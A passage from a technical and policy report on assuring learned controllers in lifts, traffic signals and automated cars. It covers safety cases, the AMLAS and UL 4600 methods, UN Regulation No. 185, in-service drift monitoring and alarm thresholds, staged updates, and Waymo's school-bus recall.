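An EU court might or might not find the controller defective. The supplier could argue that the timing was legal, that she started crossing against the signal, and that the public is entitled to expect an ordinary crossing time but not the unusually long one she was used to. Her lawyer could answer that slow walkers are foreseeable users, that pedestrians often start late, and that the supplier shortened the time without telling anyone. Meeting the legal minimum doesn't settle the matter, because the safety that people are entitled to expect is a separate test under the Directive.

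Preventing the injury is much easier than deciding the case. If the cabinet adds 5 seconds whenever someone presses the button, the main road gets green at 27.1 seconds, just after the woman arrives. With 20 button presses an hour, the main road loses 100 seconds of green, or less than 3% of the hour. But adding only 5 seconds leaves almost no margin, so the city would do better to keep the full 30 seconds for pedestrians at first and shorten that time only after watching how people cross. Keeping the full 30 seconds takes about 7% of the hour from the main road. The city should also give public notice of any cut in crossing time, including in a form that blind residents can use.

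### Checks with older, disabled and first-time users

Designers can find many of these problems in a few days with a mock-up, such as a lift panel in a lobby or a crossing marked out on the floor of a hall. The number of participants matters:

chance of seeing a problem at least once = 1 − (1 − share of users affected)^participants

With 5 participants, the chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 10 is about 41%, and with 30 it is about 96%. The number of participants has to be counted separately for each group of users, because testing with 30 sighted people won't show whether blind people can read a panel.

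- **First use.** Ask people who have never seen the system to reach the seventh floor or cross the road, without instructions. Count wrong lifts, late starts and requests for help.
- **Prediction.** Pause a simulated drive or a signal sequence and ask what will happen next and who would have to brake. A confident wrong answer is more worrying than "I don't know".
- **Changed habits.** Let regular users practise with the old timing, then switch to the new one without warning. This belongs in the hall or a simulator, never on a real road.
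- **Getting help.** Ask deaf, blind and non-speaking participants to report that they are trapped or to override a heating program, first normally and then with the network switched off. An intercom that only carries speech fails this check at once.

The results should show how the slowest tenth of each group did, since the average can be good even when a few people never get across in time. Designers need new participants for each revised version, because people who have tried the system once are no longer first-time users.

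## Writing and judging the safety case

In a safety case, developers explain why their evidence, taken together, shows that a learned controller is safe enough to use. The evidence includes hazard tables, simulator results, test logs and notes from user trials, none of which is sufficient by itself. Someone else then has to decide whether the explanation is convincing.

### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that can turn out false, such as "nobody at this crossing waits more than 90 seconds". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are whatever the argument relies on without proof. Engineers usually split a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly, and they often draw the result as a tree.

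Authors most easily leave out the argument. A log of 100,000 signal changes without an early green is good evidence about those changes, but it supports a claim about next winter only if someone explains why next winter's changes will be similar, or why the cabinet would prevent an early green in any weather.

### A short case for a learned signal controller

Suppose a supplier makes this top claim about the junction described earlier: "With this software version, these detectors and traffic at up to 50 km/h, the learned controller puts no group of road users at more risk than the timing plan it replaces." The supplier then splits the claim into four subclaims.

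| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting movements never stay green together | The learned controller can only send requests, and the conflict monitor catches faults in the equipment that carries them out | Inspection of the connections, and tests of the monitor with simulated conflicts | The list of conflicts matches the street |
| Everyone has time to clear the junction | The cabinet fixes the yellow, all-red and walking times | Timing calculations, a speed survey and logs of signal changes | Drivers and walkers behave as they did in the survey |
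| Nobody waits intolerably long | A separate timer for each movement forces a green within 90 seconds | Logs, and a test with every detector switched off | People will tolerate 90 seconds |
| The junction stays safe when the learned controller fails | The cabinet changes to a fixed timing plan, and to flashing red if that fails too | Tests with the computer crashed, disconnected and without power | The fixed plan still suits the traffic |

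The first claim is the strongest because it holds even if the network is badly wrong. A reviewer should still ask whether the learned controller can only send requests. The wiring diagram shows the intended connection, but a maintenance port or remote update tool may provide another. The supplier can settle this by trying to send forbidden commands through every connection.

For the second claim, the reviewer should find out when the speed survey took place, since a yellow that is long enough for a dry road is too short for a wet one. The evidence for the third claim shows that the cabinet enforces the 90-second limit, but that figure came from adding up the other time limits, and nobody studied how long people wait here before they cross on red. For the fourth, the reviewer should ask about a computer that keeps running on frozen detector data and sends believable requests all day, which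 is a harder case than a dead computer. The reviewer should also check the date of the fixed plan, because it may have been written before the school across the road was built.

The step from the four claims to the top claim needs the most scrutiny. All four can be true while the junction becomes more dangerous, because the lights now change in an unfamiliar order or drivers divert past the school. The supplier has to add claims about these hazards or acknowledge that they are unresolved.

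Doubts also add up. In the worst case, a reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the four claims can be only 80% sure that all four are true, before counting any doubt about that last step.

### AMLAS, the York method

Engineers can test a conflict monitor thoroughly without a special method. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for learned components, such as the camera that holds traffic at red while someone is on the crossing. The method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages, and at each one the developers complete part of the safety argument from a template.

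In the first stage, scoping, the developers take a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole junction. In this example, the requirement is that traffic stays at red while anyone is on the crossing. The developers record what the camera contributes to meeting it and what still protects people if the camera fails. AMLAS takes the requirement as given, so any hazard missed in the earlier analysis is also missing from all six stages.

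Next, the developers turn the safety requirement into requirements that testers can measure. "Detect anyone on the crossing" might become "miss at most 1 person in 1,000, including at dusk, in rain, and when the person has an umbrella, a pushchair or a wheelchair". They also have to argue that a network meeting this figure would satisfy the original requirement. A reviewer should ask where the 1 in 1,000 came from, because a figure chosen to match the score of a network the supplier already had isn't a safety requirement.

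At the data stage, the developers specify what makes the images relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For example, images taken from a height of 3 metres are less relevant if the system's camera will be mounted at 6 metres. The developers collect separate sets of images for development, for checking progress and for the final verification.

The fourth stage is learning, in which the developers choose a type of network, train it and record their reasons. The record matters because when a team trains 200 networks and keeps the best one, that network's result is partly due to luck. The record also shows trade-offs; for example, a larger network may miss fewer people but respond too slowly on the cabinet's computer.

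For verification, people who didn't train the network test it on images its developers never had. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000 people, it must detect about 3,000 people on the crossing without a miss. If only 60 of them used a wheelchair, the test shows only that it misses no more than about 1 in 20 wheelchair users. The supplier then needs more recordings of wheelchair users or a longer fixed crossing time.

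In the last stage, deployment, the developers install the network in the real cabinet and check it with the rest of the junction, where the computer may slow down in summer heat and the lens may go uncleaned. They also list the assumptions that someone must monitor while the system is in service. If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one.

AMLAS doesn't specify how well a component must perform. The York researchers designed it for supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. A signal controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted the method in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), using a small wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. For a signal controller, the reviewer asks about the simulator and the reward in place of many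 of the questions about data.

### What UL 4600 and newer work add

AMLAS covers a single learned component, while UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers a whole vehicle that needs no human driver. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco outage, was the standard's main author. It contains long lists of matters for people writing a safety case to consider, including sensor faults, maintenance mistakes and the behaviour of people around the car, and they are expected to give reasons for leaving items out. It does not prescribe a design, a test or a number of miles.

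UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims so that data from the road can show a claim to be false. The number of mapped stop signs that the car failed to report is a good indicator for the claim that the car detects stop signs, whereas crashes per million miles is a poor one. An independent assessor has to review the case. The lists help authors avoid omissions, although a tired author can also fill them in without thinking.

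*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, puts the argument for the AI component inside a larger one that also covers the ethics of the system, including who benefits and who bears the risk. The safety case for the junction would then have to include any gain for drivers that came at the expense of pedestrians.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to estimate how much confidence to place in a safety case about whether an advanced AI model could help cyberattackers. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but trying to do so revealed ways to improve the case. The same is probably true for traffic signals and cars. The 80% above is useful for showing how doubts accumulate, but a figure like that is not a good reason to approve a junction.

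### UN Regulation No. 185

Cars will be the largest trial of safety cases for AI. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes them as identical rules under two agreements. Both cover systems at SAE Level 3 and above, which do all the driving within an operating domain.

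Both require much the same of a carmaker, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft:

- A safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for safety from development until the cars are in service, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company.
- A safety case with claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
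- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, with proof that the simulator is credible.
- A recorder for safety data, and monitoring after the cars are on the road.

The authority can check the documents by asking for demonstrations or more tests. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists confirmatory testing among the checks.

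The draft global regulation requires the car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The phrase is close to the British one and equally hard to measure. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), treats the phrase as a general concept, allows for national differences, and leaves each maker to explain how it applies the comparison.

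An older UN rule for motorway driving, Regulation No. 157, defines a competent driver more precisely. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 50 km/h, the car travels 16 metres in those 1.15 seconds. If a maker assumes 1.5 seconds instead, the distance is almost 21 metres. The maker could then call its car competent even if it hit a pedestrian whom the regulation's model driver would have avoided. A reviewer should therefore ask for the assumed driver's reaction time and braking before looking at any results.

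### Why the drafters relied less on pass/fail tests

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already adds manufacturers' documentation to the tests because the systems are so complex.

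A fixed test works well for a brake but less well for a driving network, which can learn the test. A maker that knows the 20 scenarios in advance has a strong incentive to train the network on them, and even if it doesn't, passing them is weak evidence that the network can handle others. The drafters also needed a text that would work both in countries where the government approves vehicles and in countries where makers certify their own, and a safety case suits either.

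The drawback is that the draft's requirements are vague. One clause requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Two authorities could therefore read the same safety case and reach different decisions without either breaking the rules.

The UK has since reviewed the text and found requirements with no provision for assessing them, as well as assessments that don't correspond to any requirement. An authority may therefore have to confirm that a car meets a requirement without being told how to check. The guidance document should help, but its drafters plan for it to be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the Regulation is due to take effect.

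Safety cases will also be harder to make for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan has warned the drafting group that investigators may not be able to see how such a model reached a decision or find the root cause of an accident. It is also hard to argue separately that the car sees pedestrians and that it brakes for those it sees.

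The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", which would regulate AI through a company's procedures for data, training and changes instead of through AI tests specific to each product. This would be practical for authorities with few AI specialists. However, it would make the assessment of the car itself even less direct, and a well-run company can still train a bad network.

The first edition leaves other questions for later too. The UK has suggested requirements for what a car does when expected remote help doesn't arrive, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records a proposal to count animals as road users, which led some experts to ask whether cars would have to respond to insects. A second phase of work is due to deliver draft amendments by January 2029.

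### When the rules take effect

The Regulation approved in June should come into force about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and it becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. That many objections are unlikely, since the countries that voted did so unanimously. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected entry into force within roughly a month of the vote, which doesn't fit this procedure.

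Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the European Union to build the Regulation into type approval soon after adoption, and Japan and South Korea to follow.

The companion regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Carmakers do not have to follow it until a country writes it into its own law. China has moved fastest, with a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles that applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). China's delegate told the drafters that the national rules follow the draft but add more detailed provisions.

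The United States voted in favour, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not copy the text. The law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. The federal highway safety agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include a chapter on safety cases.

### Who judges the case

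The quality of a safety case depends partly on who will read it.

| System | Who judges | What they can inspect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car under Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority, usually with a testing company | The maker's procedures, the safety case and the car | The maker can choose which country to apply in |
| Car in the United States | The maker | Everything | It judges its own product, and the federal agency mostly acts after the sale |
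| Lift in the European Union | A notified body | The design documents and a sample lift | The maker chooses and pays it, and its staff may know brakes better than training data |
| Traffic signal | The city's or road authority's engineers | The cabinet, the timings and whatever the contract opens to them | They rarely have AI specialists, and the city may already have promised shorter queues |
| Electricity grid | The grid operator, with audits by a reliability body | Procedures, logs and operators' qualifications | The audits check compliance with general standards and don't approve each controller |

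The people who know a system best tend not to be independent judges of it. An American carmaker knows the most about its neural network and has the strongest reason to approve it. A city engineer can refuse a signal controller without losing a customer, but may see only a sales brochure and a week of test results.

Mutual recognition makes mistakes in approving cars more serious, because one authority's mistake affects every country that accepts its approvals. Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval also have the powers in one paragraph of the Regulation, and the British delegate answered that only the authority granting it does. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to a similar weakness in an earlier EU draft, arguing that an audit alone isn't enough to show that a car obeys another country's traffic rules and that someone should test the car on that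 country's roads.

Companies may also lack access to each other's information. The UK and its approval agency are considering whether a supplier could get approval for the driving system separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but they warn that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

A reviewer without AI training can still do a lot, including choosing test cases. For example, a city could film its own crossing in the rain and ask the supplier to run the camera's software on the recordings while the engineers watch. Small cities could share one specialist reviewer. A grid operator could ask a neighbouring operator's engineers to review the case, since they would also suffer from a mistake.

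### The objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they stop when they have enough. An engineer analysing hazards starts by assuming the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that supporters had little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

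The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The safety case, finished not long before the fire, should have identified this danger. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, didn't stop the safety case from going through.

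The Nimrod safety case had an outside reviewer, a hazard list and a formal structure, but it still failed. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

Safety researcher Robin Bloomfield and computer scientist John Rushby accept much of the criticism. In response, they propose Assurance 2.0, which requires safety-case writers to search for defeaters, or reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. The writers then refute each defeater, change the system or record it as a remaining doubt. In the signal case, a defeater might be that the 90-second timers restart when the cabinet briefly loses power. A pedestrian who has already waited 80 seconds could then wait another 90. The engineers can test this in an afternoon and fix it by serving every movement once after a restart.

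They also want authors to prefer evidence that would look different if the claim were false. One measure they use is:

strength of evidence = log (chance of this result if the claim is true / chance of this result if it is false)

Suppose a safe signal controller passes a simulation of ordinary traffic 99% of the time, and an unsafe one passes it 90% of the time. A safe controller is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so a pass moves a reviewer from even odds to just 52% confidence that the controller is safe. Suppose also that a deliberate search for dangerous traffic patterns finds no failures in 95% of safe controllers but only 10% of unsafe ones. That result is 9.5 times as likely for a safe controller, so it moves the reviewer from even odds to about 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why even a large number of passes on easy tests is weak evidence of safety.

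An author who has to list defeaters (reasons a safety claim might be false) still has an incentive to choose weak ones that are easy to rebut. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own list of hazards before they read the case, then checking which ones it omits. Better still, the approving body can pay a separate team to look for failures and let the developers see the team's tests only afterwards.

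Leveson's objection is strongest where a safety case replaces a test that engineers could have run. The length of a yellow light, the response of a conflict monitor and the force of a lift door all have clear pass marks, and nobody should be able to argue away a failure. But nobody has a sufficient pass/fail test for whether a car can recognise a child on any street and in any weather. Without a safety case, someone would still have to make that judgement, but without writing it down. Regulation No. 185 is right to require the case, but it would be stronger if it also set more fixed minimum tests.

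### Signs of a weak case

- The top claim names no software version, place or operating conditions.
- Every result is favourable, and the authors can't produce a record of failed tests.
- The pass mark first appears after the test date.
- Results cover the average user, with no separate figures for people who are slow, small or in a wheelchair.
- Several claims depend on the same camera, simulator or data, but the authors treat them as independent.
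- "Further work" stands beside a serious hazard without a name or a deadline.
- The authors list no remaining doubts, and can't say what result would have stopped them.

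## Monitoring in service and approving updates

A safety case describes one version of a controller in one set of surroundings, and both change. For example, electric scooters may have been rare when the developers collected their training images but become common later. The supplier also retrains the network from time to time, and each retraining produces a new controller. Approval at installation therefore covers only the beginning of a system's working life.

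British law requires a competent person to examine a passenger lift in a workplace at least every six months. This suits ropes and brakes, which wear slowly, but a supplier could retrain the AI that dispatches the lifts several times between two visits. A robotaxi fleet sends its maker data all day, so a new problem can show up within hours, but usually only the maker sees these data. Learned controllers need both continuous monitoring and regular visits from an independent inspector who examines the machine itself.

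### Choosing what to count

Serious injuries are too rare to give early warning, so engineers count more frequent events that tend to precede them.

| System | Early-warning events | Count them per |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | The door camera misses someone whom the light beams detect | 100,000 door closings |
| Traffic signal | The cabinet refuses a command, or someone is still crossing when traffic gets green | 1,000 signal changes |
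| Electricity grid | A proposal fails the N-1 check, or an operator rejects it | 1,000 proposals |
| Car | A near miss, hard braking or a correction by remote staff | Million kilometres |

The last column matters because a fleet that doubles in size will have about twice as many near misses even if its driving hasn't changed.

A fall in the number of times a car brakes hard can also be a bad sign, because a new network that overlooks more pedestrians makes the car brake for fewer of them. Engineers should therefore investigate a sudden change in either direction and compare the car's log with an outside source, such as a roadside camera.

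Other measures are too sensitive. The vehicle industry has warned the drafters of the UN rules on automated driving that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in lorries and buses (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The industry says such deceleration happens too often to be used as the trigger for storing detailed data over several months.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, distinguishes data drift from concept drift. In data drift the inputs change, whereas in concept drift they look the same but the right response to them has changed.

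A common way to measure data drift is to sort the inputs into groups and compare how large each group was in training with how large it is now:

shift = sum over all groups of (share now − share in training) × ln(share now / share in training)

Suppose 10% of the hours in a signal controller's training data were wet, but 25% of this autumn's hours are. In the population stability index, the wet hours contribute 0.15 × ln(0.25/0.10) and the dry hours −0.15 × ln(0.75/0.90), for a total of about 0.16. Banks use this index for credit scoring and commonly treat 0.1 as worth investigating and 0.25 as serious. Those cut-offs have no special meaning at a junction, so the engineer should set new ones from tests of how many more people the network fails to detect in wet weather.

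This calculation doesn't detect concept drift. If roadworks close a lane, a queue of ten cars produces the same detector reading but takes twice as long to clear. The computer's health readings don't help either. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model can get worse while processor load and memory use stay normal.

Engineers monitor drift instead of counting errors because the right answer is often unavailable during operation, as Naveed and colleagues explain. People can supply some of these answers by reviewing recordings. If they check 3,000 crossings each season and find that the network missed nobody, that again supports a limit of 1 miss in 1,000.

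### Setting an alarm threshold

Suppose a fleet normally has two near misses with pedestrians per million kilometres. After an update, it has seven in the first million. If such events occur independently at the old rate, the chance of seeing seven or more is:

chance = 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + … + 2⁶/6!) ≈ 0.005

Only about 1 in 200 updates that changed nothing (0.5%) would produce this result by chance, so the company should halt the update and look for the cause. The 0.5% is not the probability that the update is harmless.

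The company has to choose the threshold before the release, because afterwards someone can always argue that seven is bad luck. Choosing it means trading false alarms against missed problems over the first million kilometres:

| Halt the update at | False alarm, if the rate is still 2 | Halted, if the rate has doubled | Halted, if the rate is five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 events | 5% | 37% | 97% |
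| 7 events | 0.5% | 11% | 87% |

A threshold of seven near misses catches a disastrous update but lets most updates that double the danger continue. To catch a doubling 88% of the time with the same rate of false alarms, the company needs ten million kilometres of driving and a threshold of 33. By then the update will have caused about 20 extra near misses, so statistics should never be the only trigger. A single event should also be a trigger if a car hits a person in a way the safety case rules out, or if the learned controller trips a conflict monitor.

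Watching many measures multiplies the false alarms. With 100 independent measures, each with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm every week, the chance of at least one in a given week is:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Staff who get a false alarm every fortnight soon ignore them. Checking the same count every day, instead of once after a planned distance, also causes more false alarms, because each check is another chance for the count to reach the threshold by luck. The company could cut the allowed chance of a false alarm on each measure tenfold, but the near-miss threshold would then rise from seven to nine, and the chance of catching a fivefold increase in near misses would fall from 87% to 67%. It is better to name in advance a few measures that can halt an update, and to investigate when any of the others crosses its threshold.

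Someone must also be on duty with the authority to halt the update without approval from the people who promised its release date. A proposal from SAE International, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of how often it happens and how severe it is. That is a sensible basis for a final judgement, but the analysis can take weeks, so the person on duty should halt the update before it is finished.

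### Releasing an update in stages

The work before a release depends on what has changed.

| Change | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No intended effect on control | A new maintenance screen | Proof that control is unaffected |
| Retraining for the same conditions | More images from the same cameras | Retests, a trial without authority and a staged release |
| New conditions or more authority | Driving in snow | All of these, and fresh approval |
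| The safety layer itself | A shorter all-red time | Fresh approval, and a review of every claim that relies on the layer |

Retests should include every past failure, and engineers should compare the old and new results case by case, because an update can reduce total failures while introducing new ones. For example, the old network might fail 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one only 80, but 50 of those 80 may be scenes that the old network handled correctly. If those 50 all show children, the company should not release the new network.

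Next, the new network runs alongside the old one without controlling the car. It receives the same live inputs, and engineers review the moments when its commands differ from the old network's. This shows how the new network reacts to real weather and people without putting anyone at risk. It can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the new network's commands, because the old network is still driving.

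The company then releases the update to a few units, including some on difficult streets, and expands the release only if no alarms go off. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day, the updated cars need about 111 days to drive a million kilometres if they make up 1% of the fleet, and 11 days if they make up 10%. The first stage therefore catches only frequent failures, and a weekend without alarms is little evidence that the update is safe for the whole fleet. But staging keeps a bad update from reaching every unit at once.

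Finally, the company needs to be able to restore the previous version. It should test this in advance, because the old version may not work with a new map or a recalibrated camera.

Nirujan and colleagues found that companies can automate part of approving updates, so that a model that misses a required safety threshold never reaches live use. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed proposed such mechanisms, but fewer tested them in realistic operation or over long periods.

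### When a change needs fresh approval

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for vehicles, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker must have a certified system for managing updates and renew the certificate at least every three years. Before each release, the maker records which software versions are involved and works out whether the update affects anything that the type approval covers. If it does, the maker must go back to the approval authority. The maker must protect updates against tampering and tell the car's user about them. If an installation fails, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

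These rules ensure the authority can find out which software a car runs. They don't require a retrained network to drive at least as well as the old one, and the duty to restore the previous version doesn't apply if a worse network installs without error. UN Regulation No. 185 adds a duty to monitor automated cars in service, but its drafters have listed system updates and their thresholds as topics for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

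If every retraining needed fresh approval, makers would put off safety improvements. Regulators could instead approve a range of changes in advance. The United States Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI, under a "predetermined change control plan". For the camera at the pedestrian crossing, the plan might allow retraining on new images from the same model of camera, provided that the network still misses no more than 1 person in 1,000 in each group of users. The plan would not cover a new camera or a shorter crossing time.

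Small declines can add up over successive updates. If each update may be up to 5% worse than the one before, ten of them can make the system 63% worse (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). The plan should therefore require each version to be compared with the one the authority originally examined. An outside assessor should also check a sample of updates, since the maker has an interest in deciding that a change falls within the permitted range.

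A controller that learns while in use has no fixed version to test or return to. Supporters can argue that it adapts to a closed bridge within days instead of waiting for the next release. For high-risk systems of this kind, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment. But a few weeks of unusual traffic, or someone feeding the detectors false data, can make the controller manage traffic worse, and the changes take effect without a retest.

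A lift dispatcher can keep learning in use because its poor choices only cause delays, provided the separation described earlier holds. A driverless car should collect data on the road, and its maker should train and test the next version elsewhere. A signal controller falls between the two, so its developers could let it update its traffic forecast every night but freeze the part that chooses which signals turn green.

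### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and Georgia must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights with its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. Media reports prompted the federal highway safety agency, NHTSA, to open an investigation, according to its file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The news also led the Austin school district to review its bus camera video, which showed many more cases, none of which a bus driver had reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

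Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. An older feature makes the cars move on if they are holding up a priority vehicle, such as a bus. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The older feature had not caused this before the release, so a retest has to cover the whole system, not only the part that changed.

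| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | Its monitoring records the first known case, in which a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 cars in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations |
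| 2 December | Waymo decides on a formal recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another car passes a school bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's monitoring detected the first case within days of the wide release, but the fix took eight weeks to reach every car. The company links 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September onwards. The recall report does not mention going back to the earlier release, which might have prevented most of the citations.

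The school district Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours, about eight hours a day, noting that five violations had followed a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place. Some cars didn't have the update until 17 November, which weakens the violations as evidence against the fix. Waymo refused to suspend service because it considered the fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

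Later violations are better evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January, five more than on 20 November. The district had put the earlier rate at 1.5 a week. There were about five weeks of school between those dates, so the earlier rate would have produced about 7.5 violations. At that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Waymo's cars improved, although it would be stronger evidence if they were meeting more buses than before.

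In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. A test this short can rule out only frequent faults. If a car passes a bus wrongly once in 1,000 encounters, there is a 5% chance that the fault will appear in 50 trial encounters.

There was probably more than one cause. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), a count that starts before the August release. A fix to the car's priority rule could not have prevented the January case. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan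 answered "No", and the car drove on.

Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents caused a collision (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally. Austin's bus cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo car. Suspending the robotaxis would have moved some passengers into human-driven cars. A fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus, but Waymo has given only a national figure of "thousands" a week for its own cars.

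The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the fix was complete. So the November fix was not shown to work and evidently did not end the violations. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. At Austin's old rate, even ten school weeks without a violation would be almost impossible by chance, so something has probably improved. The new inquiry will need to establish whether the lack of citations is due to later software, better answers from remote staff or fewer citations for the same behaviour.

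### What gets reported and what is public

The school-bus violations came to light through news reports and bus cameras partly because no rule required companies to report them. NHTSA's standing order covers crashes, and these cars hit nobody. The order works better after an injury, as when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

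| System | What operators must report | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the United States | Crashes of automated cars, with the serious ones due within five days | Crash records by company, but mileage only if the company publishes it |
| Grid in North America | Large losses of supply and other listed events, usually within about a day | Annual statistics, lessons with company names removed, and full reports on major blackouts |
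| Lifts in the European Union | It varies by country | No official accident statistics for the whole EU |
| Traffic signals | Usually nothing outside the road authority | Very little, unless someone requests the fault logs |

Grid operators are the best at learning from each other, because their engineers analyse events even when nobody was hurt and share the lessons with other companies. This kind of learning is weakest for traffic signals, where two cities could have the same fault in the same learned controller and never find out.

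A shared record for signals and lifts could be simple. It should give the software version, whether the learned controller was in command, whether the safety layer intervened, and how many signal changes or door closings the unit made that month. Suppliers may object that such records expose them to lawsuits and reveal trade secrets. Removing names, as the grid industry does, answers much of this objection, but a city choosing between suppliers needs to know which had the failures.

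### Switching the AI off

The operator should write down before installation when it will withdraw the learned controller, because the decision is harder once people depend on the service. Reasonable triggers include:

- The independent safety layer fails a test, or someone gets hurt in a way that the safety case ruled out.
- An alarm threshold is crossed and the previous version isn't safe to restore.
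- The monitoring data stop arriving, so nobody can tell whether the controller is still safe.
- The same kind of failure returns after a fix.

An operator can withdraw a system from some conditions and keep it running in others. After a Waymo car had trouble with standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy, and all affected cars had the new limits by 20 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). In May it stopped using freeways because its cars had entered construction zones. According to Waymo (2026), it began installing an update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

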